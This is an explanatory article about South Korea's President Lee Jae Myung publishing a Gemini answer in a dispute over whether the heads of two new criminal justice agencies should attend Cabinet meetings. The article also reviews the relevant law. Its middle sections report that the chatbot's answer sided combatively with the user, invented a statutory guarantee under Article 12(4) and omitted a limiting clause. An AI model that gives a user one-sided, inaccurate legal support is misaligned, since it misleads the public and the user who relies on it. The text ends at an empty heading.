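# President Lee Jae Myung's use of Gemini in South Korea's Cabinet attendance dispute

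## The two new agencies and who sits in Cabinet meetings

On 21 October 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published an answer from Gemini, Google's AI chatbot, to rebut critics who did not want the heads of two new criminal justice agencies in Cabinet meetings. Opposition politicians asked Gemini their own questions and published answers that supported the opposite view. The dispute drew wide attention because a head of state had cited a chatbot on a constitutional question, and because the two agencies could one day investigate or prosecute him and the people around him.

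Gemini is a generative AI system that answers typed or spoken questions in ordinary language. In April, Lee had told Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, that Gemini sometimes gave answers that missed the question, according to 凤凰网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the Seoul daily Chosun Ilbo.

### From one prosecutors' office to two agencies

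For 78 years, South Korea's Prosecutors' Office could open major criminal cases itself, add to what the police had found, and then decide whether to indict (Jung, 2026, *Korea abolishes Prosecutors' Office after 78 years*). A prosecutor who has spent months building a case is badly placed to judge objectively whether it belongs in court. The office could also quietly decline to build a case, and outsiders would rarely see that decision.

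Both complaints had a long political history. Each change of government brought accusations of "targeted investigations" and politically motivated charges, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea abolishes state prosecution service after 78 years, launches new agencies* (2026). Under President Yoon Suk Yeol, himself a former prosecutor general, prosecutors failed to properly pursue people close to him, according to U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *South Korea Reins In Its Powerful Prosecutors*. Among them was his wife, Kim Keon-hee, who was accused of financing a stock manipulation scheme. At a press conference on 3 July 2025, in his first month in office, Lee argued that no single body should hold the power both to investigate and to indict, according to 전남일보's *檢수사기소분리이견없어…대출규제는맛보기* (2025). He added that public opposition to the change had largely faded since the presidency of Moon Jae-in, and that the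 prosecutors had brought this on themselves.

The legislation came in stages. An amendment to the Government Organization Act, which sets up ministries and agencies and states the president's power to supervise them, abolished the old office effective 2 October 2026. 법무부's *공소청법안* (2026), the Justice Ministry's bill for one of the successor agencies, states its aim as a system in which investigators and prosecutors can check each other. Prosecutors would no longer open investigations, but in March 2026 the government was still leaving open for public debate whether they could fill gaps in investigations by others, according to 검찰개혁추진협의회's *검찰개혁법안(정부·여당안)에 대한 설명자료* (2026). A revision of the Criminal Procedure Act that summer settled the question by stripping prosecutors of all investigative authority, according to The Korea Times' *Lee says police will be biggest power* (2026).

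A serious case now passes through at least two agencies. The Serious Crimes Investigation Agency (SCIA), the police or the Corruption Investigation Office for High-ranking Officials (CIO, an existing body that investigates certain offences by senior officials) gathers the evidence. The Prosecution Service asks the courts for warrants when investigators apply for them, reviews the file, decides whether to indict, and argues the case at trial. Prosecutors who find the evidence incomplete may request more investigation but, as Jung notes, they can neither compel the police or the SCIA to do it nor do it themselves. Critics doubted that prosecutors could properly pursue a case under these limits, and feared that the reform would give the police too much power.

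The SCIA's jurisdiction covers seven categories of crime: corruption, major economic crime, defence procurement, organised drug trafficking, national security, cybercrime and "law distortion", a new offence aimed at judges, prosecutors and investigators who knowingly misapply the law. According to The Korea Times' *New major crimes unit, police likely to face friction over unclear jurisdiction* (2026), the revised law does not specify how serious an offence has to be to count as "major", and the police already investigate all seven categories. A committee to settle disputes over jurisdiction will not exist until after 5 February 2027, so until then the agencies have to resolve them among themselves.

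The list of crimes matters a good deal to the Cabinet dispute because it determines whom the agency can investigate. The government first proposed nine kinds of crime and cut them to six in February 2026, before the law-distortion offence was added. According to 검찰개혁추진단's *중대범죄수사청법안 및 공소청법안 재입법예고 실시* (2026), a release from the government's reform task force, the cut removed crimes by public officials, election crimes and major disasters. Accusations against people in power could easily fall under the first two, so the cut narrowed the agency's political reach but did not eliminate it. A corruption case can involve a minister or a party treasurer as easily as a company director. The national security category also covers insurrection and treason, the only offences for which the Constitution allows prosecutors to charge a sitting president. Asia Business Daily reported that Cho Won-cheol, the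 minister of government legislation, expected the SCIA to essentially take over the role of the old Central Investigation Department, the unit of the Supreme Prosecutors' Office that once handled the country's biggest political corruption cases.

*Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports the opposition's argument that the SCIA might have to investigate the president, his party or his officials. This was a fair description of the agency's remit. Lee's legal position made the matter even more delicate. His trials on corruption allegations have been on hold since his inauguration, and the Prosecution Service is now responsible for maintaining indictments.

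### Whose agencies they are, and who picks their heads

법제처's *2026년도 법제업무편람* (2026), the government's handbook on lawmaking, reprints the articles of the Government Organization Act that place the Prosecution Service under the Minister of Justice and the SCIA under the Minister of the Interior and Safety, who also oversees the national police. Both are therefore formally what Koreans call outer agencies, bodies under a ministry that have a specialised task and their own head. Other outer agencies include the Korea Forest Service, the National Fire Agency and the Coast Guard. Much of Lee's case for attendance rests on this similarity.

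The president appoints the head of the SCIA after a nine-member committee recommends at least three candidates, the interior minister nominates one of them, and the National Assembly holds a hearing. Asia Business Daily's *Head of Serious Crime Investigation Agency Requires Recommendation and Hearing* (2026) describes a draft decree under which a candidate needs the support of two thirds of the committee. Asia Business Daily's *Anyone Can Recommend Candidates for BMCI Chief* lists the first committee's members as two vice-ministers, three people chosen by the interior minister, and four others from the court administration, the bar and the law schools. The government's side therefore has five of the six votes it needs. This is a limited check on the appointment, and it does not loosen the chain of command once the new head takes office.

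The head of the Prosecution Service keeps the title of prosecutor general. The title has some legal significance because Article 89 of the Constitution requires the State Council to deliberate before the president appoints a prosecutor general. Asia Business Daily reported that No Man-seok, then acting prosecutor general, cited that clause in September 2025 when he warned his staff that abolishing the office could be unconstitutional. The heads of both new agencies rank with vice-ministers, whereas the old prosecutor general ranked with ministers.

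Neither agency had a permanent head on its first day, and the SCIA opened with about 1,900 of its 2,874 authorised staff, according to The Korea Herald's *South Korea launches scaled-down prosecution, new investigation agency in major reform* (2026). Kim Ji-yong received his letter of appointment as the first SCIA chief on 19 October, but the Prosecution Service still had only an acting head in November. Lee's choice of Kim had already caused trouble in his own Democratic Party, where Choo Mi-ae, the governor of Gyeonggi Province, openly attacked it. Lee's approval rating was already low, at 33.8 percent in mid-September after nine straight weeks of decline, according to Yi (2026) in *Lee's bungled personnel picks hold back his agenda*.

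### The State Council and the custom of staying away

A Cabinet meeting in South Korea is a session of the State Council. Under Article 88 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea*, the council deliberates on important policies within the executive's power. The president chairs it, the prime minister is vice-chair, and it has 15 to 30 other members, mostly ministers. It must consider certain matters, including declarations of war, treaties and draft constitutional amendments. Members can submit agenda items and call for a meeting.

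Officials who are not Cabinet members may attend its meetings under an arrangement called *baeseok*, which lets them speak but not vote. The Government Organization Act names several officials who may do so when necessary, such as the heads of the food and drug safety ministry and the data ministry, and also allows others designated by statute. They cannot put items on the agenda themselves and must ask the prime minister to do it. The relevant article does not name the heads of the SCIA and the Prosecution Service, which is one reason the legal argument required more than a quick reading of the statute.

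The SCIA chief's lack of a vote does little to answer the critics, who feared that the Cabinet would influence him. An investigator who sits every week with the president and the ministers, and takes notes while the president speaks, may find it harder to open a case against one of them, and the public may find it harder to believe that he would. Lawyers raised a version of this worry in 서울신문's *김지용 중수청장 첫 공식 일정이 ‘국무회의’ 참석…중립성 지킬까* (2026), arguing that contact with people who might come under investigation would add to doubts about fairness.

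Under earlier governments, prosecutors general stayed out of Cabinet meetings to protect the independence of their investigations, as 곽 (2026) recounts in *李대통령 "한달에 1번쯤은 오시라"…4번 다 간 중수청장*. By the Chosun Ilbo's count, no prosecutor general attended in the 25 years from 2000, and a police chief did so only three times. These figures come from a summary by the Chinese news site Guancha, carried by 凤凰网, which doesn't date the three exceptions or explain how the newspaper counted. They are consistent with Korean reporting by 안 (2026), who wrote in *“수사 정치화 청산” 강조한 김지용, 국무회의 참석* that heads of investigative bodies had not attended in the past. If the count is right, six presidents from both political camps kept to the custom, but its long history doesn't show whether the law requires it.

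### When Lee changed the practice

Reports differ on when Lee began asking for attendance. Yi says he has called for it since January 2026, while 凤凰网 places the start at the end of 2025. According to 곽, Lee instructed the ministries' outer agencies to attend Cabinet meetings on 30 December 2025. That order would first have affected the January meetings, so the accounts probably describe the same decision. The order also matched a common view in the Democratic Party that the prosecutors' office had never been more than an outer agency of the Justice Ministry.

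In October, Lee pointed out that the heads of the forest, fire and coast guard agencies already sat in on Cabinet meetings (이, 2026, *李 “제미나이에 물어보니 위헌적 억지”… 중수청장·공소청장 국무회의 배석 불가론 반박*). But some of them may attend because of the December order, which covered outer agencies in general. If so, the comparison with the two new agencies shows that Lee treats his agencies alike, but it is weaker evidence of what earlier presidents thought proper.

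Months before the abolition of the old prosecutors' office, its acting head and the acting police chief began to attend Cabinet meetings. Herald Business reported that at the 27th meeting of 2026, after the local elections of 3 June, Lee ordered the acting prosecutor general to enlarge a joint team of prosecutors and police that was investigating a shortage of ballots on polling day. This is the most telling episode in the record so far. Lee gave the order in a formal meeting and the press reported it, which is better than a private telephone call. But he was still giving an instruction about a particular, politically sensitive investigation, even if it concerned the size of the team and not whom to charge.

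The practice became a national argument only when Kim Ji-yong attended on 20 October, the day after his appointment. The acting heads of the Prosecution Service and the police also attended, according to *김지용 국무회의 배석 논란…李 "위헌적 억지" 반박에 野 "기가 막혀"* (이, 김 and 김, 2026). Conservatives objected, and so did People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a progressive civic group, which urged the government to refrain from regular attendance because it would damage the appearance of fairness.

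Kim Jong-cheol, the acting police chief and Lee's nominee for the permanent post, gave the most practical defence of the new arrangement in written answers to reporters on 9 November. He argued that the police need to coordinate with ministries to prevent crime, manage traffic and respond to disasters. This is a good argument for including the police, but it is much weaker for an agency that only investigates and hardly applies to one that only prosecutes. Kim added that he had attended several Cabinet meetings and that none had dealt with a specific case. That is hard to reconcile with the ballot-shortage order, unless he was absent that day or regards the size of an investigating team as a staffing matter rather than discussion of a specific case.

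Lee softened his position slightly on 27 October, telling the agency heads that they need not force themselves to come when they had other business, though he would like to see them about once a month. Even so, 곽 reported that by 10 November the SCIA chief, Kim Ji-yong, had attended all four Cabinet meetings since his appointment.

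## What Lee posted on 21 October 2026

Lee had made the legal case for attendance himself before he posted Gemini's version of it. At the Cabinet meeting on 13 October, he said he found it hard to agree with the complaint that heads of investigative bodies did not belong there. According to iNews24's *李 "수사·공소 기관장 국무회의 참석은 헌법상 당연"* (2026), he based his argument on the Government Organization Act. He said that Article 5 defines the central administrative agencies, Article 11 has the president direct and supervise the heads of all of them, and Article 12 gives the prime minister the power to do the same on the president's orders. He concluded that attendance followed as a matter of course.

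He also gave a reason that had little to do with the statute. Other agencies grant permits, licences and patents, which directly affect people's interests, and he did not think such work justified leaving an agency out when the government shares its general direction. He accepted that the Cabinet should not tell investigators what to do in individual cases. This argument is better than the statutory one because it addresses the critics' concern, but its weakness is that licensing officials rarely have to decide whether to open a case against the president.

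### Attendance before the post

The acting prosecutor general had been attending Cabinet meetings since 20 January 2026, although some accounts of the dispute describe attendance as something President Lee was planning. Lee Jeong-hyun, the acting head of the Prosecution Service, and Jeon Jong-min, the SCIA's deputy chief, attended the 6 October meeting, the first after the two new agencies opened.

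Lee asked the SCIA that day to investigate the crimes of powerful and wealthy people without hesitation and regardless of party, iNews24 reported. He also asked for a thorough investigation of cases that had raised public suspicion. He named no case, but he was in effect asking the agency to prioritize those.

Objections began well before the SCIA had a permanent chief. Joo Jin-woo, a lawmaker from the People Power Party (PPP), the main conservative opposition party, compared the agency heads to courtiers standing before a king. In a statement of 15 October, which 곽 quotes, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy accepted that the president has the power to direct and supervise administrative agencies, but denied that this power settled whether the heads of investigative and prosecuting bodies should sit in his meetings. It argued that regular attendance puts political pressure on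 them even when nobody mentions a case, and that the presidential office should ask them to come only when strictly necessary.

The presidential office saw no problem with Kim Ji-yong's first attendance on 20 October, according to Segye Ilbo's *정치 중립성 논란에도 국무회의 간 김지용* (2026). 이, 김 and 김 reported that Lee told Kim to do the agency's work strictly, without sorting people into friends and opponents, and to investigate corruption by powerful people of any rank. Kim replied that he would get the SCIA established, complete the reform of the prosecution system and protect the public's rights.

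It is hard to object to the content of that exchange, because a president who tells an investigator on live television to spare nobody makes it a little more embarrassing to interfere later. The critics objected to the setting. Park Choong-kwon, a PPP spokesman, complained that the broadcast had shown only an agency chief taking dictation from the president. Lee Ki-in, the interim leader of the small Reform Party, doubted that investigators summoned to sit in front of the president could properly investigate those in power.

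### The answer, claim by claim

On the morning of 21 October, Lee posted a text on X headed "I asked Gemini". It reads like a short legal brief against the critics, and most of its premises concern the structure of the executive. Article 66 of the Constitution places executive power in a government headed by the president. Article 11 of the Government Organization Act gives him power to direct and supervise the heads of all central administrative agencies. The SCIA and the Prosecution Service are such agencies, so he supervises their heads too.

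Another premise is that the heads of important agencies may sit in on Cabinet meetings and speak about their own work if the prime minister designates them. A passage quoted in NewsTomato's *"AI에 물어봤다…중수청장 회의 배석 불가는 억지"* (2026) cites Article 12(4) of the same Act for this rule. But eight days earlier, Lee had cited Article 12 for the prime minister's power of supervision. The mismatch is a good reason to check the citations before relying on them.

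On these premises, according to the answer, critics contradict themselves if they accept that the president supervises the agencies but want the agencies' heads kept out of an official meeting. Its conclusion is that officials under the president's supervision should attend, help coordinate government business and discuss their own work openly, because this accords with responsible constitutional government. According to the closing passage, preventing this would disable the president's supervisory power and leave the investigating and prosecuting bodies as a sanctuary behind closed doors, beyond democratic control.

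The reasoning has a gap, because there is no contradiction in supervising an official who does not attend Cabinet meetings. A president can supervise an agency through its minister, written orders or its budget, and none of these requires the agency's head to attend. Jeong Jeom-sik, the PPP's floor leader, made this point on 23 October when he said that lawful means of supervision already existed. Earlier presidents also had prosecutors general under them and did not have them attend. There may still be good reasons to prefer attendance.

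The premise about meetings is also too weak to support the conclusion the answer draws from it. If the answer states the rule correctly, some agency heads *may* attend, but a critic can accept that and still think the president should not invite these two. People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy had taken roughly that position six days earlier, when it accepted the power of supervision but disputed that regular attendance was wise. Most of the answer therefore defends a point that the most careful critics had already conceded. None of the passages the press quoted discusses investigative independence, which was what the dispute was about.

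The labels are much stronger than the argument supports. The answer calls the case against attendance *gwebyeon* ("sophistry"), and the post also contains the phrase *wiheonjeok eokji*, roughly "unconstitutional obstinacy". *Eokji* means stubbornly pressing an unreasonable claim. The stated conclusion is only that attendance accords with good constitutional practice. Even if that is right, the opposite view would be unwise but not unconstitutional.

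Newspapers disagreed about who wrote the phrases "sophistry" and "unconstitutional obstinacy". Segye Ilbo, in a report at 10:15 that morning, attributed both to Gemini. Twenty minutes later, iNews24 attributed the whole text to Lee, but by mid-afternoon it was describing both phrases as part of Gemini's answer. "Sophistry" clearly comes from the text that Gemini generated. "Unconstitutional obstinacy" probably does too, although in some reports it reads more like Lee's own summary of the answer. The distinction matters little for judging Lee's conduct, since he chose to publish both phrases. It matters more for judging the answer, because a chatbot producing such a phrase unprompted is different from one repeating it from the question.

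### No prompt, no version, no link

Lee published only Gemini's answer. He did not include his prompt, link to the conversation or say which version of Gemini he had used. Press accounts quote the answer at length but don't provide these details either. Yi refers to the president's questions, in the plural, but quotes none of them. Lee Ki-in mocked the post as government by copying and pasting from Gemini, which fairly describes its form.

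Lee did not publish his prompt, so it is unclear whether he asked neutrally if the heads of the two agencies may attend Cabinet meetings or asked for a rebuttal of people who say they may not. The answer's combative tone and one-sided treatment fit a request for a rebuttal better, but they do not prove that he made one. He could also have asked several rounds of questions and published only the last reply, or trimmed it. Without the prompt, readers could not put the same question to Gemini and compare the results, and they had only Lee's word that the text came from Gemini.

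Lee already had the conclusion and its main support, Article 11, by his Cabinet remarks on 13 October, so the post does not show him finding out what the law was. The day after the post, he similarly said that he had not needed Gemini to give him an answer. The missing prompt therefore matters more, because a user who already holds a firm view can easily write it into the question.

### What Lee wrote himself

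Lee published two more posts the same day, both in his own words. In one, he compared the SCIA and the Prosecution Service with the forest, fire and coast guard agencies. He wrote that they are simply two more agencies that answer to the president, the prime minister and a minister. He said it was a mistaken habit to treat bodies with investigative powers as special, and that correcting it was part of "normalising the abnormal".

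In the same post, Lee promised not to direct the investigation of specific cases, just as he does not tell ministers which permits to grant, so people need not worry. In the other post, a reply to an internet user, he argued that democratic control of an agency matters as much as the independence of its work. He wrote that investigations and patents are both part of the state administration for which the president answers as the people's representative. He also wrote that prosecutors, like forest service officials, should be loyal only to the public, not to the president, and that nobody should try to make them loyal to him.

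These two posts are fairer to the other side than the answer Lee had just shared. In them, he acknowledged that independence has value, weighed it against democratic control, and offered a limit on his own conduct. If he had published only these posts, people would probably have spent the following days arguing about that limit and much less about Gemini.

The promise depends on Lee's own restraint, and neither he nor a successor would break a law merely by going back on it. It covers only the direction of specific cases, and it is not always clear what counts as a specific case, as the ballot-shortage order shows. It also does not answer the objection from People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy that attendance creates pressure even when the president gives no instruction about a case.

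Lee went further in another post on 22 October, the day his office said he had used Gemini only to check the law. iNews24 quotes him as writing that giving up supervision of the SCIA would violate the Constitution and the Government Organization Act, be grounds for impeachment, and amount to the crime of dereliction of duty. He added that exempting the agency from public meetings was not a way to secure its neutrality. Jeong replied the next day that forcing the agency heads to attend was the real ground for impeachment.

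Both men were overreaching. Few critics, if any, had asked Lee to stop supervising the agency, and attending a meeting is far from an impeachable offence. The doubts within Lee's own camp were more sensible. Kim Yong-nam, a senior policy official in the Democratic Party, thought the new SCIA chief might reasonably come once or twice to introduce himself but should avoid attending every time, if only for appearances. Kim Joon-hyung, floor leader of the Rebuilding Korea Party, which is broadly sympathetic to the government, accepted attendance when needed but opposed making it permanent.

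### Attendance after the post

Kim Ji-yong attended Cabinet again on 27 October, and Lee defended Kim's presence at some length during the meeting. Lee thought ministers were less likely to ask an investigator for private favours, or give him improper orders, in a public meeting than elsewhere. He also said that investigative bodies had not stayed neutral in the years when their heads did not attend, according to iNews24.

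Lee's best argument is that the meetings are public. A president can pressure an investigator without a Cabinet meeting, and a meeting in front of cameras is a poor place to try. But openness protects against secret orders, and the critics were just as worried about visible deference, which cameras make worse. Lee's argument about the past shows only that staying away was not enough to keep prosecutors neutral, though it may have helped.

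Lee's remarks about duty that day were hard to reconcile. He described attendance as a legal obligation, then excused the agency heads from coming when they were busy, on the ground that only Cabinet members have to be there to vote. His request that they come about once a month, which NewsTomato also reported, amounts to an invitation. That position is sensible, but it greatly weakens the claim that keeping the agency heads out of the meetings is unconstitutional. If the president can excuse the SCIA chief from three meetings in four, the chief's absence does not prevent presidential supervision.

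Reporters expected Kim to attend less often after that, but he was there again on 3 November, along with the acting heads of the Prosecution Service and the police. Lee opened the meeting by checking that the agency heads had come. According to Insight's *李대통령이 “한 달 한 번쯤 오시라” 했는데* (2026), Lee said that people doubted whether the new system would properly investigate abuses of power and financial crimes with many victims, and that the agencies needed to act forcefully to dispel those doubts. He also called for a strong response to people who spread falsehoods for profit or political ends.

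No individual case came up in these remarks, so Lee had kept his promise as worded. Governments routinely tell law enforcement which kinds of crime to prioritize. Political falsehood is an awkward priority, though, because a president's opponents are among the likeliest suspects, and the people who would have to investigate and charge them were in the room.

The 10 November meeting was closer to Lee's description of an ordinary agency reporting on ordinary business. Lee asked how recruitment was going, and Kim said the SCIA would fill its vacancies by February and described plans for its premises, according to 이데일리's *국무회의 4주 연속 참석 김지용…李 질문에 "중수청 인력 내년 2월 충원"* (2026). An agency head can reasonably discuss staffing with the president in person, although he could also report on it in writing. When reporters asked Kim that day about his attendance, he said only that it was necessary in some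 respects, 곽 reported.

Kim's run of attendance ended on 17 November, when Lee was abroad and Prime Minister Han Seong-sook chaired the meeting. That day the Cabinet approved promulgating a bill for a special counsel to investigate whether prosecutors had fabricated charges against Lee and others, according to The Korea Times' *Cabinet passes motion to promulgate bill mandating special counsel probe* (2026). As an investigator, Kim had good reason to miss that discussion, and Lee had told him he was free to stay away. But if the purpose of attending is to share the government's direction and coordinate with ministries, that purpose also applied on 17 November.

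이데일리 reported that Kim returned on 24 November, once Lee was back in the country. That is the latest report of his attendance. He had attended five of the six weekly meetings since his appointment, missing only the one Lee did not chair.

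## Does the law support the answer Lee shared?

The answer Lee posted correctly said that South Korean law lets the president bring the heads of the SCIA and the Prosecution Service into Cabinet meetings. But the law does not require their attendance, so the answer was wrong to call the opposite view unconstitutional. It also cited a paragraph of the Government Organization Act for a rule that the paragraph does not contain.

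### The provisions on supervision and attendance

Article 66(4) of the Constitution makes the president head of the executive but does not cover who attends meetings, so the argument has to rest on the Government Organization Act and a decree made under it. The handbook from the Ministry of Government Legislation (법제처) reprints both as they stood in January 2026, along with the articles of the Act that took effect on 2 October.

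Under Article 2, the ministries and agencies that the Act sets up are all central administrative agencies. Article 35 sets up the Prosecution Service and Article 37 the SCIA, so the answer classified both correctly. Under Article 11(1), the president directs and supervises the heads of all these agencies "in accordance with statutes and decrees". Article 11(2) lets him suspend or cancel their orders and decisions if he finds them unlawful or improper.

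Article 12(4) leaves the rules for running Cabinet meetings to a presidential decree. Article 13 lists the officials who may attend when necessary. The list omits the two agency heads but allows others whom a statute designates.

The most relevant rules are in the decree, the Cabinet meeting regulations. Article 8 names twelve officials who sit in on meetings by default, among them the president's chief of staff, the chair of the Fair Trade Commission and the mayor of Seoul. No head of an outer agency is among the twelve, but the chair of the meeting, normally the president, may have other officials in important positions sit in if he thinks it necessary. A separate paragraph lets him, on the same condition, call in the heads of outer agencies to speak about their own work.

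That is enough to make attendance lawful. 라 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 與野, 중수청장 국무회의 배석 '공방'…"중립성 훼손" vs "위법 아냐"[종합]* reports that Chae Hyun-il, a Democratic Party lawmaker, asked Kim Ji-yong at a National Assembly audit on 26 October whether it was illegal for him to attend, and Kim replied that it was not. Kim had an obvious interest in that answer, but the regulations support him.

The Democrats relied on Article 13 of the Act as well as Article 8 of the regulations. Article 13 is the weaker basis because, unlike Article 8, it helps only if a statute designates these two officials, and nobody named such a statute in the exchanges that 라 reports. The same report's descriptions of both articles match the January text, so the attendance rules had apparently not changed by October.

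### The citation of Article 12(4)

The table compares the provisions cited in Gemini's answer with their actual content. It also includes two citations from Lee's remarks on 13 October, as iNews24 reported them.

| Claim | Provision cited | What the provision contains |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answer: executive power belongs to a government headed by the president | Constitution, Article 66(4) | The same rule |
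| Gemini's answer: the president directs and supervises all agency heads | Act, Article 11(1) | The same rule, with the limit "in accordance with statutes and decrees" |
| Gemini's answer: a statute guarantees that heads of important agencies designated by the prime minister may attend and speak | Act, Article 12(4) | A presidential decree sets the rules for running Cabinet meetings |
| Lee: definition of central administrative agencies | Act, Article 5 | Commissions for work that needs independence (the definition is in Article 2) |
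| Lee: the prime minister supervises agency heads on the president's orders | Act, Article 12 | Cabinet meetings (the prime minister's power is in Article 18) |

The serious error concerns Article 12(4). The post, as quoted by NewsTomato, cites that paragraph for the rule about agency heads whom the prime minister designates. The paragraph is actually the authority for making the regulations, as their first article states. It is one sentence long and contains nothing about agency heads, attendance or designation.

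The answer described something close to a real rule. Article 8 of the regulations lets agency heads sit in on Cabinet meetings and speak about their work. Article 12(4) authorises those regulations, so a reader who followed the answer's citation could get close to the relevant rule.

But the details are wrong. The power to call in an agency head belongs to the chair, so the prime minister has it only when standing in for the president. It comes from a decree, which a president can change without the National Assembly. Most importantly, the chair can choose whether to use it. If a statute guaranteed attendance, as the answer claimed, keeping an agency head out might well be unlawful, so the invented guarantee makes the answer's conclusion look much better supported than it is.

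iNews24 gives a slightly different version of the passage, which cites the Act together with the Cabinet meeting regulations and leaves out the prime minister. The two outlets may have used different parts of a long post, or one of them may have tidied the wording. The iNews24 version points to the right source, but it still has a statute guaranteeing what is only a discretion under a decree.

Lee's own slips were less serious. The words he read out on 13 October about the prime minister closely match Article 18, so he had the right rule but the wrong article number, which anyone could quickly correct by checking the Act. His slips might also explain why the prime minister appears in Gemini's version of Article 12. Lee had already connected that article with the prime minister's powers, and Gemini could have repeated the mistake if his prompt used the same numbering. This is a guess, because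 he did not publish the prompt.

The answer also left out an important condition when it paraphrased Article 11. The passages that iNews24 quotes describe the president's constitutional duty and legal power to supervise every agency head, but omit the words "in accordance with statutes and decrees". Lee had included those words when he read Article 11 aloud on 13 October. They make his supervision subject to other laws, including any law that protects investigators from instructions about a case.

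Sung Ki-hong, Lee's senior secretary for public relations, told reporters on 22 October that Lee had only been recalling provisions so clear that even an AI would confirm them, according to iNews24. That is a fair description of Article 11(1) but not of Article 12(4), for which the AI supplied a rule that the article does not contain. Segye Ilbo reported criticism that Lee had relied on a private company's AI when he could have used an official legal review. The minister of government legislation, who could have provided one, is among the twelve officials who sit in on every Cabinet meeting.

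### From supervision to "unconstitutional"

With its citations corrected, the argument is that the president supervises the heads of all central administrative agencies, including the SCIA and the Prosecution Service, and may call the heads of these two into Cabinet meetings, so excluding them is unconstitutional.

Everything before the "therefore" is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If the president may invite someone, he may also choose not to. The argument would support a ban on exclusion only if a rule required him to use this power, and the Constitution, the Act and the regulations contain no such rule.

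The regulations weigh against the answer Lee shared. Under Article 8, the head of an outer agency attends only when the chair calls him in. If his absence violated the Constitution, so would the regulations and all the Cabinet meetings that earlier presidents held without their prosecutors general.

The president can also supervise the two agencies when their heads do not attend Cabinet meetings, contrary to the answer. Article 11(2) lets him cancel an unlawful order by the SCIA chief without meeting the chief. The ministers responsible for the agencies are full Cabinet members, and under Article 7(4) a minister can directly instruct the head of an outer agency on important policymaking. If the president wants the SCIA to focus on financial fraud, he can tell the interior minister at the meeting, and the minister can instruct the chief the same day.

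Read on its own, the second paragraph of Article 11 might also allow the president to cancel the prosecutor general's decision to pursue or drop a case simply because he found it improper. Lee claims no such power and has promised to stay out of specific cases. So he too accepts that the president should not use all the supervisory power over prosecutors that the article appears to give him, and he cannot settle the question of attendance just by pointing to that power.

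The answer attacked a view called *baeseok bulgaron* in Korean, which can mean that the agency heads are not allowed to attend. It is right to reject that claim, and Article 8 of the regulations is enough to refute it. But the more careful critics only asked the president for restraint, and such a request cannot be unconstitutional.

A statute that prohibited Lee from inviting the two heads would raise a harder constitutional question, though he and his critics were not arguing about such a statute. Lee could argue that the National Assembly had intruded on the executive power that Article 66(4) places under him. Defenders of the statute could reply that Article 13 of the Act already regulates attendance, so the legislature may regulate it further.

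Lee's claim that supervision is a duty has a better basis. Article 11(1) says that the president directs and supervises, not that he "may" do so, and a president who refused to supervise an agency at all would arguably be breaking it. But on 27 October, according to iNews24, Lee described attendance at public meetings as a legal obligation, which mistakenly treats attendance as if it were the same as supervision. An agency head may well be obliged to attend if the president orders him to, as with most lawful orders from a superior, but that obligation comes from the order, which Lee is free not to give.

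### Why the agency heads might stay away

Attendance and absence are both lawful, so the real disagreement is about which is wiser. Opponents of attendance have a good case, and their strongest arguments do not depend on suspecting Lee of anything.

They can first point to the Government Organization Act itself, which treats the two agencies somewhat differently from the forest, fire and coast guard agencies with which Lee compared them. The Act requires a separate statute to set the organisation and duties of the Prosecution Service, the SCIA and the police, but the articles on Lee's three examples have no such clause. The law enforcement agencies' founding statutes, and not just Article 11, therefore determine how far the president's control over them extends, though this doesn't make them independent of him.

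Statutes of this kind can limit who may give instructions about a case. Under the old Prosecutors' Office Act, the justice minister could direct prosecutors in general, but in a specific case could direct only the prosecutor general. This was meant to put a well-known senior official between a politician and the prosecutor handling the case. That official could refuse or object, and the public could hold him responsible if he gave in. The protection depends on his willingness to resist, so anything that draws him closer to the politicians is a reasonable concern.

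In the passages the press quoted, Gemini's answer cites neither agency's founding statute. A lawyer advising on the limits of the president's control would read those two laws first. Omitting them is a more serious fault than the wrong citation, because the answer covers only the general law on the president's powers, yet claims there is no legal argument for the other side.

Article 5, which Lee cited by mistake, also gives his position some support. It allows the government to set up commissions for work that needs independence. The National Assembly could have chosen a commission for serious crimes, but it chose ordinary agencies under ministers, and it must have known that ministers answer to the president. Critics can still ask for distance between Lee and the investigators, but the law did not take the agencies out of the executive.

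The strongest argument against attendance is that the head of the Prosecution Service has a conflict of interest, because he works for a man his agency is prosecuting. Cho Yong-sool, a PPP spokesman, pointed out that investigations related to Lee's suspended trials continue, iNews24 reported. Opponents also feared that prosecutors might withdraw charges, according to Segye Ilbo. Nothing can fully remove the conflict while Lee is president, but regular meetings between Lee and the agency's head make it more visible and possibly worse.

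Jeong Jeom-sik, the PPP's floor leader, went further and said Lee was trying to influence his own trials. He offered no evidence for this in the remarks iNews24 quotes, and a president who wanted to do that would probably act less publicly than in a televised meeting. The conflict of interest is a better argument because it doesn't require a bad motive, just as judges withdraw from cases in which they have a stake without anyone having to show that they would rule unfairly.

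Another argument is that attending Cabinet meetings could make agency heads defer to the president. Lee Ki-in, the Reform Party's interim leader, recalled that the president had publicly berated a minister, Jeong Eun-kyeong. In a post quoted by iNews24, he argued that if the president scolded the heads of investigative agencies on camera in the same way, they would learn to check his expression before they checked the law. None of the reported exchanges with Kim Ji-yong was like that. But a president can make an agency head want his approval without shouting, and an official who has just been embarrassed in front of the whole country is in a poor position to open a case against the government.

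Kim's evidence at the audit shows how hard it can be to stay away. Park Sang-woong, a PPP lawmaker, asked whether he had objected when he was told to come. 라 reported that Kim said he was well aware of the public's concerns and had raised them when he discussed attendance with the interior ministry. He attended anyway. The ministry may have persuaded him that the concerns were mistaken. Or he may not have felt able to refuse, having been appointed only the day before, which is what the critics feared.

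Legal scholars played a limited part in the public argument. The Chosun Ilbo, as relayed by 凤凰网, reported worries among academics and lawyers that attendance went beyond a question of law and broke a social consensus that successive governments had respected. The account names none of them, so we can't tell how many people held this view. Because they objected to a broken consensus rather than a broken law, they may not have disputed Lee's legal position.

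People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy carries more weight because the same account describes it as friendly to the ruling party, and it had nothing obvious to gain from embarrassing Lee when it asked him for restraint. At the audit, Kwon Young-jin of the PPP cited the group's statement and asked Kim whether he should stay away if the public was concerned. That was a weak argument, since the public can be concerned about something harmless. The group's actual objection, that regular attendance is itself a form of pressure, does not depend on public opinion.

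### Lee's replies

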